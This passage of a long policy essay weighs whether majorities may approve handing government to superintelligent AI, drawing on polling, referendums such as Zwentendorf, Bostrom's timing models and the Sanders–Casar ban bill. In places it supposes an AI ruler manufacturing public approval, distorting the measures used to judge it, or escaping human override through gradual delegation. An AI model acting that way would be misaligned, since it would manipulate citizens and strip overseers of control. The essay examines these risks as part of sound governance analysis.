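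### Predicting considered views

A faster alternative to centuries of reflection is to have language models predict what people would conclude. The models are already fairly good at predicting what people say now. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

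Doctors have long relied on other people to predict what incapacitated patients would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted the patient's preferred treatment 68% of the time. Hospitals accept that error rate because they can't ask the patient. Predicting the preferences of survey respondents, who can answer for themselves, has to offer something that asking them does not.

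Neither figure measures how well anyone can predict a person's views after months of argument. When Republican support for one immigration policy fell by 39 points at America in One Room, at least 39 in every 100 Republican participants must have changed their answer. A model that had perfectly predicted their original answers would have been wrong about the final answers of everyone who changed. A fair test would record a model's predictions before a deliberative poll, compare them with participants' final answers, and check whether they were more accurate than assuming that nobody would change their mind.

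High accuracy would not guarantee the right majority either. Suppose 45% of people would favour handover after reflection and 55% would oppose it. A model classifies every supporter correctly but misclassifies 15% of the opponents as supporters. It is right about nearly 92% of people, yet its estimate of support is 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55 ≈ 53%. If the company that trained the model stood to gain from handover, people would find it hard to accept an error in that direction as an accident.

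Predictions could still help pollsters decide what to tell people. If a model predicted that many supporters of handover would change their minds on learning that it was irreversible, a pollster could tell half the sample that handover is irreversible and see whether the supporters among them changed their minds.

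## Whether a majority may settle the matter for good

Some people would choose handover even knowing that it is irreversible. Suppose they make up 65% of the public, have heard both sides, and have held their view for a year. Suppose they have also confirmed it in a referendum, which, unlike a survey, gives citizens notice and an equal right to take part. If even this majority has no right to impose handover permanently on the other 35% and on everyone born later, no poll can settle the matter.

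### Binding later majorities

The case for letting the majority decide starts from the fact that constitutions bind people who never voted on them. According to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, Austria's parliament cannot revise the whole constitution without a referendum, and a third of the members of either chamber can force one on a partial amendment. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. Few people think such rules are unfair to the generations that inherit them.

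Refusing to choose is also a choice, and it would be just as irreversible for people who died of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. So no one could follow a rule against ever doing anything irreversible.

So a majority may bind its successors in some ways. Austrians who dislike their constitution can still replace it if enough of them agree, and the German rule protects later voters' power to decide. Handover would be unusual in ending that power, and Thompson's principle of trusteeship and Christiano's limits on majorities both count against it for that reason.

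Losing a vote is also easier to accept when the losers can try again. A party that loses an election keeps its members and arguments and knows when it can compete again, so it has good reason to accept the result peacefully. A 25-year-old who lost a vote on handover would live with the result for the rest of her life, however many people she later persuaded. The winners also need a chance to reconsider. If a quarter of the 65% came to regret their choice and nobody else changed sides, support would fall to 49%, and most people would have a ruler they did not want and could not remove.

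### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible step such as handover gains 100 units of value if people later endorse it and loses 300 if they do not, and there is a 70% chance that they will. Suppose also that waiting reduces the value by 10 units and reveals whether they will endorse it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) | −20 |
| Refuse for good | | 0 |
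| Wait, then act only on endorsement | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 | 60 |

Waiting is worth 70 minus the loss from delay, so refusing for good is better once that loss exceeds 70. Acting now is worse than refusing, however large the loss from delay is. Even if the chance of endorsement were 95%, waiting with a loss of 10 would be worth 85, compared with 80 for acting now.

These figures assume that refusing loses nothing. If it meant giving up medical advances worth 50 units, acting now (−20) would be better than refusing (−50). Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) − 10 = 45, and acting now would be better than waiting only if the loss from delay exceeded 75 units. Someone who favors acting now therefore has to show that delay would cause a very large loss, as well as that permanent refusal would be a mistake.

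The other assumption is that waiting reveals the answer. Nobody can poll people who don't exist yet, and if people already under AI rule approve of it, the AI might have produced that approval. The nearest substitute is a reversible trial, in which an AI system governs one city for, say, ten years and residents can dismiss it. If such a trial gave the right answer 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−300) − 10 = 28. That is still much better than acting now, though 80% may be generous, because a trial in a city that can dismiss its AI government is weak evidence about a world that can't.

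### What delay costs

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that delay is harmful. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

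His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

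In Bostrom's later models, safety research reduces the risk over time, and waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. For many settings he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The models therefore support waiting for evidence, but not for as long as many opponents of superintelligence would like.

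Bostrom's arguments do not show that a majority may choose handover. A heart patient risks her own life, whereas launching superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, not future generations, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply particular policies. People might also get the medical benefits of superintelligence without letting it govern. If humans can control it, they can use its cures and postpone handover for as long as they like. Building a superintelligence they can't control amounts to handover, and Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delay then applies to both.

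Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If a 75-year-old and her granddaughter vote on a ten-year wait, the grandmother is much less likely to live to the end of it. This is a serious objection to any rule that lets a minority make a majority wait.

Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a rival country imposes handover untested while we wait, with the same expected value of −20. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × (−20) − 10 = 33. That is still better than acting now, because the rival would only be taking the gamble we would otherwise take ourselves. Going first would be justified only if the rival's handover had an expected value below about −197. Anyone who believes this of a particular rival would need to argue for it.

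Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or to the military, governments might become more repressive to enforce the pause, and a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. All of these risks count against waiting, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Voting away self-government

Even if the losses from delay were too great, people might have no right to vote themselves out of power. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. A majority that voted for handover would similarly give up its own freedom, along with the minority's.

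Countries sometimes give up powers by popular vote. Martinovsky (2012) reports in *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* that two-thirds of Austrian voters approved joining the European Union in 1994. But Austrians elect members of the European Parliament, and their country may leave the Union.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether AI authority could be legitimate under much better conditions than those of a handover. He imagines a superintelligent system that at least tries to do its job and has authority over a single area, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He tests this arrangement against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and finds that it would fail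 four of them however the system was built. Better institutions might solve two of these failures, the pressure to keep widening the system's mandate and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, on public reason and non-domination, need new political theory.

Public reason is John Rawls's requirement that those in power justify what they do with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A superintelligence might govern well precisely because it can think in ways that humans can't follow, and in that case publishing every step of its reasoning would not help it meet this requirement. If an AI's reasoning were merely hidden, better tools might reveal it.

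On Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses it. The usual remedy is to limit a powerful official's mandate or replace her. Rost argues that this remedy fails when the power comes from a permanent difference in ability, because a right to override an AI is worth little if humans can't use it in practice.

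One could object that Rost judges superintelligence by standards from democratic theory that it was bound to fail, since by definition it exceeds human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the requirement of accountability. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who judges governments purely by results would reject the standards themselves. She could point out that most people accept independent central banks without understanding monetary policy. But legislators can see whether inflation is on target, and can appoint someone else if it isn't. Rost worries that a superintelligence could shape the measures by which people judged it. Results that people can count for themselves, such as infant deaths, would be harder to distort, which is a reason to trust AI with narrow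 tasks before broad ones.

Handover would meet these requirements even less well than Rost's arrangement, because people could neither override the AI nor decline to renew its mandate. A majority's founding vote for AI rule would not make up for this, because it would not give people an explanation of a law the AI made fifty years later or a way to resist it. Unless someone solves both problems, a majority does not seem entitled to vote away self-government for everyone. It may still give AI systems powers that people could take back in practice.

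### The Zwentendorf vote

Austria's dispute over nuclear power shows how little a single vote may settle. By 1978 the country had spent about eight billion schillings on a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. On 5 November that year, Austrians voted on a law allowing it to start. The ballot offered a plain yes or no, unlike Sweden's two years later. Voters rejected the law by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%. Turnout was 64%, so fewer than a third of registered voters had said no.

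The result stopped the law but did not forbid anyone to run the plant. Martinovsky writes that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky and his colleagues feared the owners would go to court to get an operating licence. On 15 December parliament therefore banned the use of nuclear fission for energy. A later parliament could have repealed this ordinary law, so in December 1979 the lower house resolved unanimously that nobody should change it unless two-thirds of the house first approved a bill to do so and that bill then went to another referendum.

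In 1980 supporters of the plant organised a petition to repeal the ban and opponents organised a rival one, but neither had any effect. Heindl, Köck and Resch's motion of March 1985, *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie*, proposed a second and final referendum. A yes vote would have ended the ban automatically, and a no vote would have made it part of the constitution. As new evidence, the motion cited a parliamentary subcommittee's judgement that seven of eight safety problems were solved, and a recent Soviet offer to take the spent fuel, which was the eighth problem.

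That referendum never took place. The owners agreed the same month to liquidate the company. Total costs had reached 14 billion schillings, according to *after the referendum*, a page on the plant's website. Later that year, members of the upper house, the Bundesrat, were still asking why the government had not arranged another vote. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, argues that this disaster, rather than the 1978 vote, ended the dispute, and that the political parties did more than the public or the protest movement to create today's consensus against nuclear power. Important evidence for each side appeared years after the vote, so it would have been a mistake to make the 1978 result unchangeable, whichever side had won.

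The vote also partly reflected what people thought of Kreisky, who had indicated that he might resign if he lost. He stayed, and in 1979 his party won the best result in its history. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, by a campaigner against nuclear power, describes a poll of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980 in which 52.5% still opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote supported it. The pollsters thought many opponents were supporters of Kreisky's party who would rather stay at home than vote against the party's position. If so, the same public could have produced either result, depending on who turned out.

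### Supermajorities, repeat votes and other safeguards

Many steps short of handover would also be hard to reverse, so the kind of majority they require matters. The Austrian votes would have produced different outcomes under different rules.

| Rule | Outcome with the votes of 1978 |
|---|---|
| Most valid votes | No wins, 50.5% to 49.5% |
| 60% of valid votes | Neither side wins |
| Half of all registered voters | Neither side wins (no 31.6%, yes 31.0%) |
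| Most of the nine provinces | Yes wins, five to four |

When neither side wins, the default applies, but people may disagree about what the default is. Opponents of the Zwentendorf plant could say that the default was to leave it off, since it had never run. Supporters could reply that the default was to start it, since it had already met the legal requirements for starting.

A supermajority protects a decision against small changes of opinion. If 51% of voters approve something, the majority disappears when about one supporter in fifty changes sides, but at 65% it takes almost one in four. The vote still measures only present support, so 70% approval does not mean a 70% chance that later people will endorse the result. If the law also requires a minimum turnout, opponents can help defeat a proposal by staying at home. In Lithuania's 2008 referendum, 91% of those who voted wanted to keep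 the Ignalina nuclear plant open for longer, but the result did not count because turnout was 48% and the law required 50%.

Repeated votes guard against a temporary mood if supporters must win several in a row. When the public is evenly divided, each vote is roughly a coin toss, so requiring three consecutive wins, several years apart, would reduce the chance of approval to about one in eight. If supporters could keep calling votes until they won once, their chance over three votes would be about seven in eight. A rule for handover should therefore require consecutive wins and restart the count after a loss.

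An expiry date ends an arrangement unless people renew it. Rome gave its dictators emergency powers for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. People might have no way to punish an AI ruler. An expiry date would also be of little use if humans had forgotten how to run courts and power grids, so governments would have to spend considerable sums keeping trained people ready to take over.

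Requiring concurrent majorities, meaning a separate majority in each country or region, would stop populous countries from imposing an arrangement on the rest. In Austria's 1978 referendum, the small province of Vorarlberg voted 84% no, and its no lead of about 86,000 votes outweighed a yes lead of more than 50,000 in the rest of the country. But separate majorities are hard to obtain. If each of ten world regions independently had a 90% chance of approving something, the chance that all ten would approve it would be only 35%.

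All these safeguards favour the status quo, and that can be unfair. Under a 60% rule, 41% of voters could block a medical technology that the other 59% wanted, and some of the 59% would die before the next vote. A legislature could reduce this unfairness by applying the safeguards only to steps that later voters could not undo. Ordinary majorities could still build, pause or regulate AI, but the safeguards would apply both to handover and to a ban that no later parliament could repeal.

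The safeguards would also have to cover a gradual loss of control like the one Caviola describes. Rost warns that legislatures could bring it about through proper votes, one area at a time. If the special rules applied only to a formal vote on handover, this gradual process would never trigger them. Legislatures would need to check regularly whether humans could still take back everything that had been delegated, and stop delegating if humans could not.

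## Whether public preference should limit or only inform those who decide

A majority may be entitled to refuse handover even if it is not entitled to impose it on everyone. Some proposals for governing superintelligence rely on this asymmetry by letting the public block a step without treating public approval as permission to take it.

Consent works this way in medicine. A patient can veto an operation, but her agreement does not make a reckless one acceptable, because the surgeon still needs good evidence that it will help. Refusing handover also lets people reconsider later, which may not be possible once they accept it.

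Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in 2023 how much permission AI developers need "before irrevocably changing society", as Vox reported. Given the asymmetry, part of the answer is that developers need the public's permission and must also show that their work is safe and respects people's rights.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, applies the asymmetry to building superintelligence. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Public support alone could not end the ban, but a lack of it would be enough to keep the ban in place. Meeting both conditions would not guarantee that the ban ends.

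DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for debaters, argues that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban because opponents can always point to an unmet condition. That is plausible for scientific consensus, since experts have disagreed about the danger for years and a determined minority could continue to. It is less plausible for buy-in, which can change within a few years and can be measured by a survey or a vote. But someone would first have to define buy-in, which the Statement does not do.

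### What would count as buy-in

Suppose 45% of people approve of building superintelligence, 30% oppose it and 25% are unsure. Building can go ahead if only a majority's refusal can block it, but not if it needs a majority's approval. The two rules differ because the first counts unsure people with those who approve and the second counts them with those who oppose. "Strong buy-in" is a requirement for approval, so the Statement would give the public more than a power to refuse. Under that requirement, the result could depend on whether the pollster offered "don't know" as an answer.

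The Statement also does not specify which population must give its buy-in. Americans cannot give buy-in for people in other countries, but a country may forbid its own companies from building superintelligence regardless of what other countries think.

Polls and votes could also produce different results. The Niskanen Center's *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* introduces research by Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw on how well opinion in American states predicts the results of ballot measures. The two are related, but large majorities in polls shrink substantially at the ballot box, partly because voters can see that they would be changing the law. A proposal to ban superintelligence would probably lose support in this way, as would a proposal to lift a ban already in force.

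Someone would have to measure public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and AI companies want to build, so neither should certify that the threshold has been met. An electoral commission or a national statistics office would be more credible, especially if it set the questions and the threshold years in advance. It would also have to check for AI persuasion, because a company that needed public approval would have a strong reason to produce it. Petitions are no substitute, since they count only the people who agree. The Statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, about one for every 115,000 people alive.

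### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make such a ban American law.

- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, gives the definition as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.
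- A pause on advanced AI, which generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had written safety rules.
- Approval in advance. Developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and would need its permission before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.
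- A ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions.
- Up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules, and for companies what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".
- A policy of seeking international agreements, so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere.

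Unlike the Statement, the sponsors' proposal does not depend on public buy-in. The pause would end when officials had finished their work, whatever the public thought. The ban would last until a later Congress repealed it, which Congress could do even if most Americans objected. Public preference would therefore limit the decision only through elections.

The bill also covers much more than superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and GPT-4 probably exceeded that level in 2023. Depending on how officials interpret "deceive", the ban on precursor characteristics might cover current chatbots. So public refusal of superintelligence would not by itself justify everything in the bill. The 68% support that Data for Progress found does not settle this either, because the poll came before the sponsors introduced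 their final text. Their 3 September summary had defined superintelligence more broadly, including AI that only matched humans across a broad range of tasks.

The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

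That exit poll shows that AI mattered to voters, but not what they wanted done about it. Many places also voted against data centres on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that higher electricity bills and noise cause much of the opposition to them. Congress can reasonably treat the election as a reason to act on AI, but calling it a public rejection of superintelligence would be an overstatement.

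### Which option is the default

A power to block a step is useful only if people agree on what counts as a step. This is easy for handover, because humans hold final authority now and would keep it by refusing. It is harder for building superintelligence, because superintelligence does not exist yet, but companies are already trying to build it and no American law forbids them, so both building it and banning it would be changes.

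In Politico's September poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Neither side had a majority, so the effect of requiring majority approval depends on which policy needs it. Development would go on if the requirement applied to a pause, and stop if it applied to continuing.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". His administration has also ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, so those who want restraint must change the law. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". Casar says that relying on companies' voluntary commitments,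 based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". He exaggerates, because most new software needs nobody's permission, but drug companies do have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

The argument from consent to risk favours Casar, since it places the burden of proof on whoever would expose other people to grave danger. But a ban would also impose burdens on people who disagree with it. Engineers would face prison, and some patients might lose a chance of a cure. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban after the election, someone who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, saying AI-powered research could save his life. He has not consented to a ban any more than Casar's supporters have consented to superintelligence. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs,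 but the bill could still stop the most capable systems researchers might want to use.

Neither allowing superintelligence nor banning it is a neutral default, so requiring public approval only for building it needs another justification. The most promising one is irreversibility. It would make public approval necessary for a superintelligence that nobody could control, but not for an ordinary law against superintelligence, because voters could replace the legislators who passed it. This argument favours the bill's permanent ban, which has no expiry date but could be repealed. The ban is hardest to defend to dying patients, for whom even a short delay is irreversible. They deserve at least an explanation of why the law could not exempt the research they need.

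A national refusal to build superintelligence may also fail to prevent it from being built. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If another country would build superintelligence anyway, the refusal would affect who built it and when, but people could still face the risk they had voted against. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, as the bill would require, but not to treat the refusal as consent, because people can object to a risk they cannot escape.

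A legislature could also give public refusal less force than a veto. It could let officials go ahead against a majority's wishes if they published their reasons, answered the main objections and won a second vote after the next election. This rule suits risky but reversible steps, such as letting AI systems decide planning applications.

### Whether popular beliefs are evidence about justice

So far, public refusal has counted because people have a claim to refuse. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), the political theorist David Miller argues that philosophers should also test a theory of justice partly against what ordinary people believe. Such a theory is meant to guide people who live together, and it cannot do that if they find its principles impossible to accept. Miller acknowledges that everyday beliefs can be confused and contradictory. He wants theorists to find the principles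 underneath them, which may show that some of the beliefs are mistaken.

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's experiments illustrate the kind of evidence Miller has in mind. They asked small groups to agree on a rule for distributing income before anyone knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Hardly any chose John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, although Rawls had argued that people in a similar position would choose it. On Miller's approach, this counts against Rawls. Similarly, if people in many countries insisted on being able to dismiss even an excellent ruler, it would count against any theory on which a government's results are all that matter.

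In *Social Justice: Why Does It Matter What the People Think?* (2003), Adam Swift doubts that the popularity of a belief about justice is a reason to think it true. Slavery was no less unjust in societies where nearly everyone accepted it. The test is whether people have good reasons for their beliefs, and a philosopher can assess those reasons without knowing how many people share them. Swift accepts that public opinion still affects what reformers can achieve and what a government may legitimately do.

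Swift seems right that a view's popularity cannot establish what justice requires. But philosophers are a small group with similar educations, so they share blind spots. When a belief is common in very different societies and people still hold it after discussing it, philosophers have reason to look for something they have missed. Brief answers to an online questionnaire give them much less reason.

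*Political Theory and Public Opinion: Against Democratic Restraint* (Alice Baderin, 2016) argues against theorists who think a commitment to democracy should restrain philosophers from defending conclusions most citizens reject. A philosopher who argues for handover when 90% of the public opposes it does not impose anything on them, and they may learn something from explaining why she is wrong. A minister who acted on her argument would impose something, because the 90% would have to live with the result. So rejecting restraint for theorists does not free officials from it, and a minister who believes the public is mistaken about justice may still have no right to act on that belief.

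### Filtering public views through ethical theory

Officials who want to learn from public opinion without obeying it need a way to decide which opinions to use. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose one in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021). In reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Savulescu and his colleagues extend this method to public policy, using surveys as one source of judgements. They look for agreement between public attitudes and competing ethical principles, and give the public more influence where reasonable people disagree about the ethics.

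Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Many preferred to save more lives, which most ethical theories support in such a case. Many also preferred to save people of higher social status, which hardly any theory supports. A regulator using the method could adopt the first preference and disregard the second.

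The same method could sort answers about human–AI arrangements.

| Public view | Support in ethical theory | What a decider would do |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to dismiss whoever governs them | Strong: it respects people as equals and lets them correct mistakes | Treat it as a limit on every arrangement |
| Digital minds that can suffer do not matter, because they are not human | Weak: most theories treat suffering as important whoever experiences it | Set it aside and publish the reasons |
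| Permanent human control is better than shared rule | Divided: theories disagree about what humans would owe digital minds | Give public preference considerable weight |

The method explains why officials may ignore some majorities but not others. It also gives a lot of power to whoever applies it, because the result depends on which theories they choose. A committee of utilitarians might find little support for the view in the first row if AI governed very well, while a committee of republicans, who think freedom requires that nobody hold unchecked power, would treat it as fundamental. Adding a religious tradition that gives humans a special status might rescue the view in the second row. The public could reasonably ask who chose the theories. When the theories agree, officials would reach the same answer without a survey. The method is therefore most useful on questions where the theories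 disagree, as long as the committee names its theories before it sees the poll.

### Ends from voters, means from specialists

Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, told the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that policymakers should ask voters what they want from policy and which direction society should take. He said policymakers should not take the specifics of solving these problems from voters or polls.

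This works well for some questions. Voters can say that they want to keep the power to dismiss their rulers, and engineers can work out whether a particular off switch would preserve it. But ends and means are hard to separate in the institute's own polling. In a survey of 1,118 Americans in September 2023, 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. For most people this is probably a means of avoiding something else, such as extinction or unemployment, even though it sounds like an end. In the same survey, 67% favoured restricting how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might fall behind China, while 14% disagreed. Respondents' answers depend on what they think falling behind would lead to.

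Suppose a woman would accept superintelligence for its cures if the risk of catastrophe were below 5%, and would otherwise want a ban. She favours building it if specialists tell her the risk is 1%, and a ban if they tell her it is 30%. Her goals are the same in both cases, but her choice depends on the specialists' forecast, so a government that left forecasting to specialists would also be leaving them the decision.

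Specialists do not agree on the forecast, either. In the Los Angeles Times, two AI company employees who support the Sanders–Casar bill describe the danger differently. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", while Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. People who want to build superintelligence would probably rate the danger lower.

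Choosing the means to a goal also involves value judgments. For example, a specialist might conclude that only constant inspection of private computers could enforce a ban. Voters should decide whether that is too much surveillance, and they could not have done so when they were asked only about the goal.

A better survey would ask respondents for conditional preferences, such as whether they would allow superintelligence if the risk of catastrophe were 1%, 5% or 20%, and which restrictions they would accept to prevent it. Voters would then set the acceptable risk, and specialists would publish estimates of the actual risk that others could challenge. Many people find small probabilities hard to judge, so their thresholds would be rough. But the answers would still show how much of the disagreement is about facts, which can't be learned from the percentage for or against a ban.

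### Consultations run by AI companies

AI companies now conduct some of the largest surveys of public opinion on AI. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov sampled each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico separately, and weighted the results to match the population. The margin of error was 0.6 points nationally, but as high as 9.1 points in one state.

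Curing disease was among the top three hopes of 48% of respondents, while 64% worried about job losses. Asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% put legal liability for companies among their top three answers, 44% chose safety over growth and 27% chose slowing development for safety. The other 73% did not necessarily oppose slowing down, because they may have liked three other answers better. The sample of 52,000 makes these figures very precise, but it cannot make up for missing questions. None of the published results gives the share who want nobody to build superintelligence, or who would accept handover.

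The most awkward result for Anthropic is that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. If public preference only informs those who decide, Anthropic remains free to choose how to respond to people's wish that companies not make these decisions. Treating that preference as a limit would be a reason to move major decisions elsewhere, but the survey does not show where. Only 20% trusted the federal government, although 71% wanted government involved, and even independent experts had the trust of only 43%.

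It is unclear what the survey changed. Anthropic describes its proposals for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or recall dangerous systems as relevant to the findings. It does not claim that the survey led to these proposals, and it does not commit to following later results. But it plans to repeat the survey, which will at least create a public record that others can use to criticize it.

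The exercise in which Americans helped revise Claude's constitution had a more traceable effect. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and used the principles to train a research model. Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a released model. The effect on that product was real but small, and Anthropic decided which clause to use.

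Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises by how much power an organisation gives up. They illustrate the levels with rules about how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What happens to the public's rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | The company adopts the public's rules unless it rejects them by a procedure fixed in advance |
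| 3 | The public's rules bind the company if they are feasible |
| 4 | Certain events automatically start a new binding process |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes happen |

Level 1 corresponds to informing, level 2 to constraining, and level 3 to settling. Neither of Anthropic's exercises went beyond level 1. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels too fast, because an organisation could bind itself to a decision made by poorly informed or unrepresentative participants.

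A higher level would not fully answer Obsolete's complaint that such exercises are market research, because even at level 3 the public's decision binds the company only on the question the company asks. For example, a panel that fully controlled how Claude persuades people would have no say over whether Anthropic should develop a superintelligence. A company could put that question to a panel, but it would still choose the participants and the options for a decision that affects everyone.

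Obsolete also collects Dario Amodei's statements about democratic control. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, and that this would take years. He also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology will arrive before the institutions meant to govern it. His worry about slow legislatures is reasonable for rules that need frequent revision, but it is a poor reason to exclude them from the decision to build, because a company that thinks legislators need more time can wait.

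On questions that are properly theirs to decide, companies could still make their consultations more than market research. Before the interviews, a company could publish which decision the answers will affect, what result would change its plans and who outside the company will check that it keeps its word. If 60% of users then objected to AI companions that discourage people from switching them off, for example, the company would have to change the product or publicly break its promise.

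## One survey judged from start to finish

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults. The headline result was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute published this result on 19 October and cited it when it launched the Statement the same week.

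### What the pollster asked and found

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and they answered online between 29 September and 5 October. The firm reports that it selected everyone at random and weighted the answers to match the population, and it gives a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents read about "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included inventing technologies, designing better AI and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read about "Expert-level AI", which matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. For each kind, they rated the listed benefits and risks as reasons for or against developing it.

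The headline comes from a question about how companies should develop each kind of AI. The report paraphrases the answer options and does not include the questionnaire.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| A middle group the report calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
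| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

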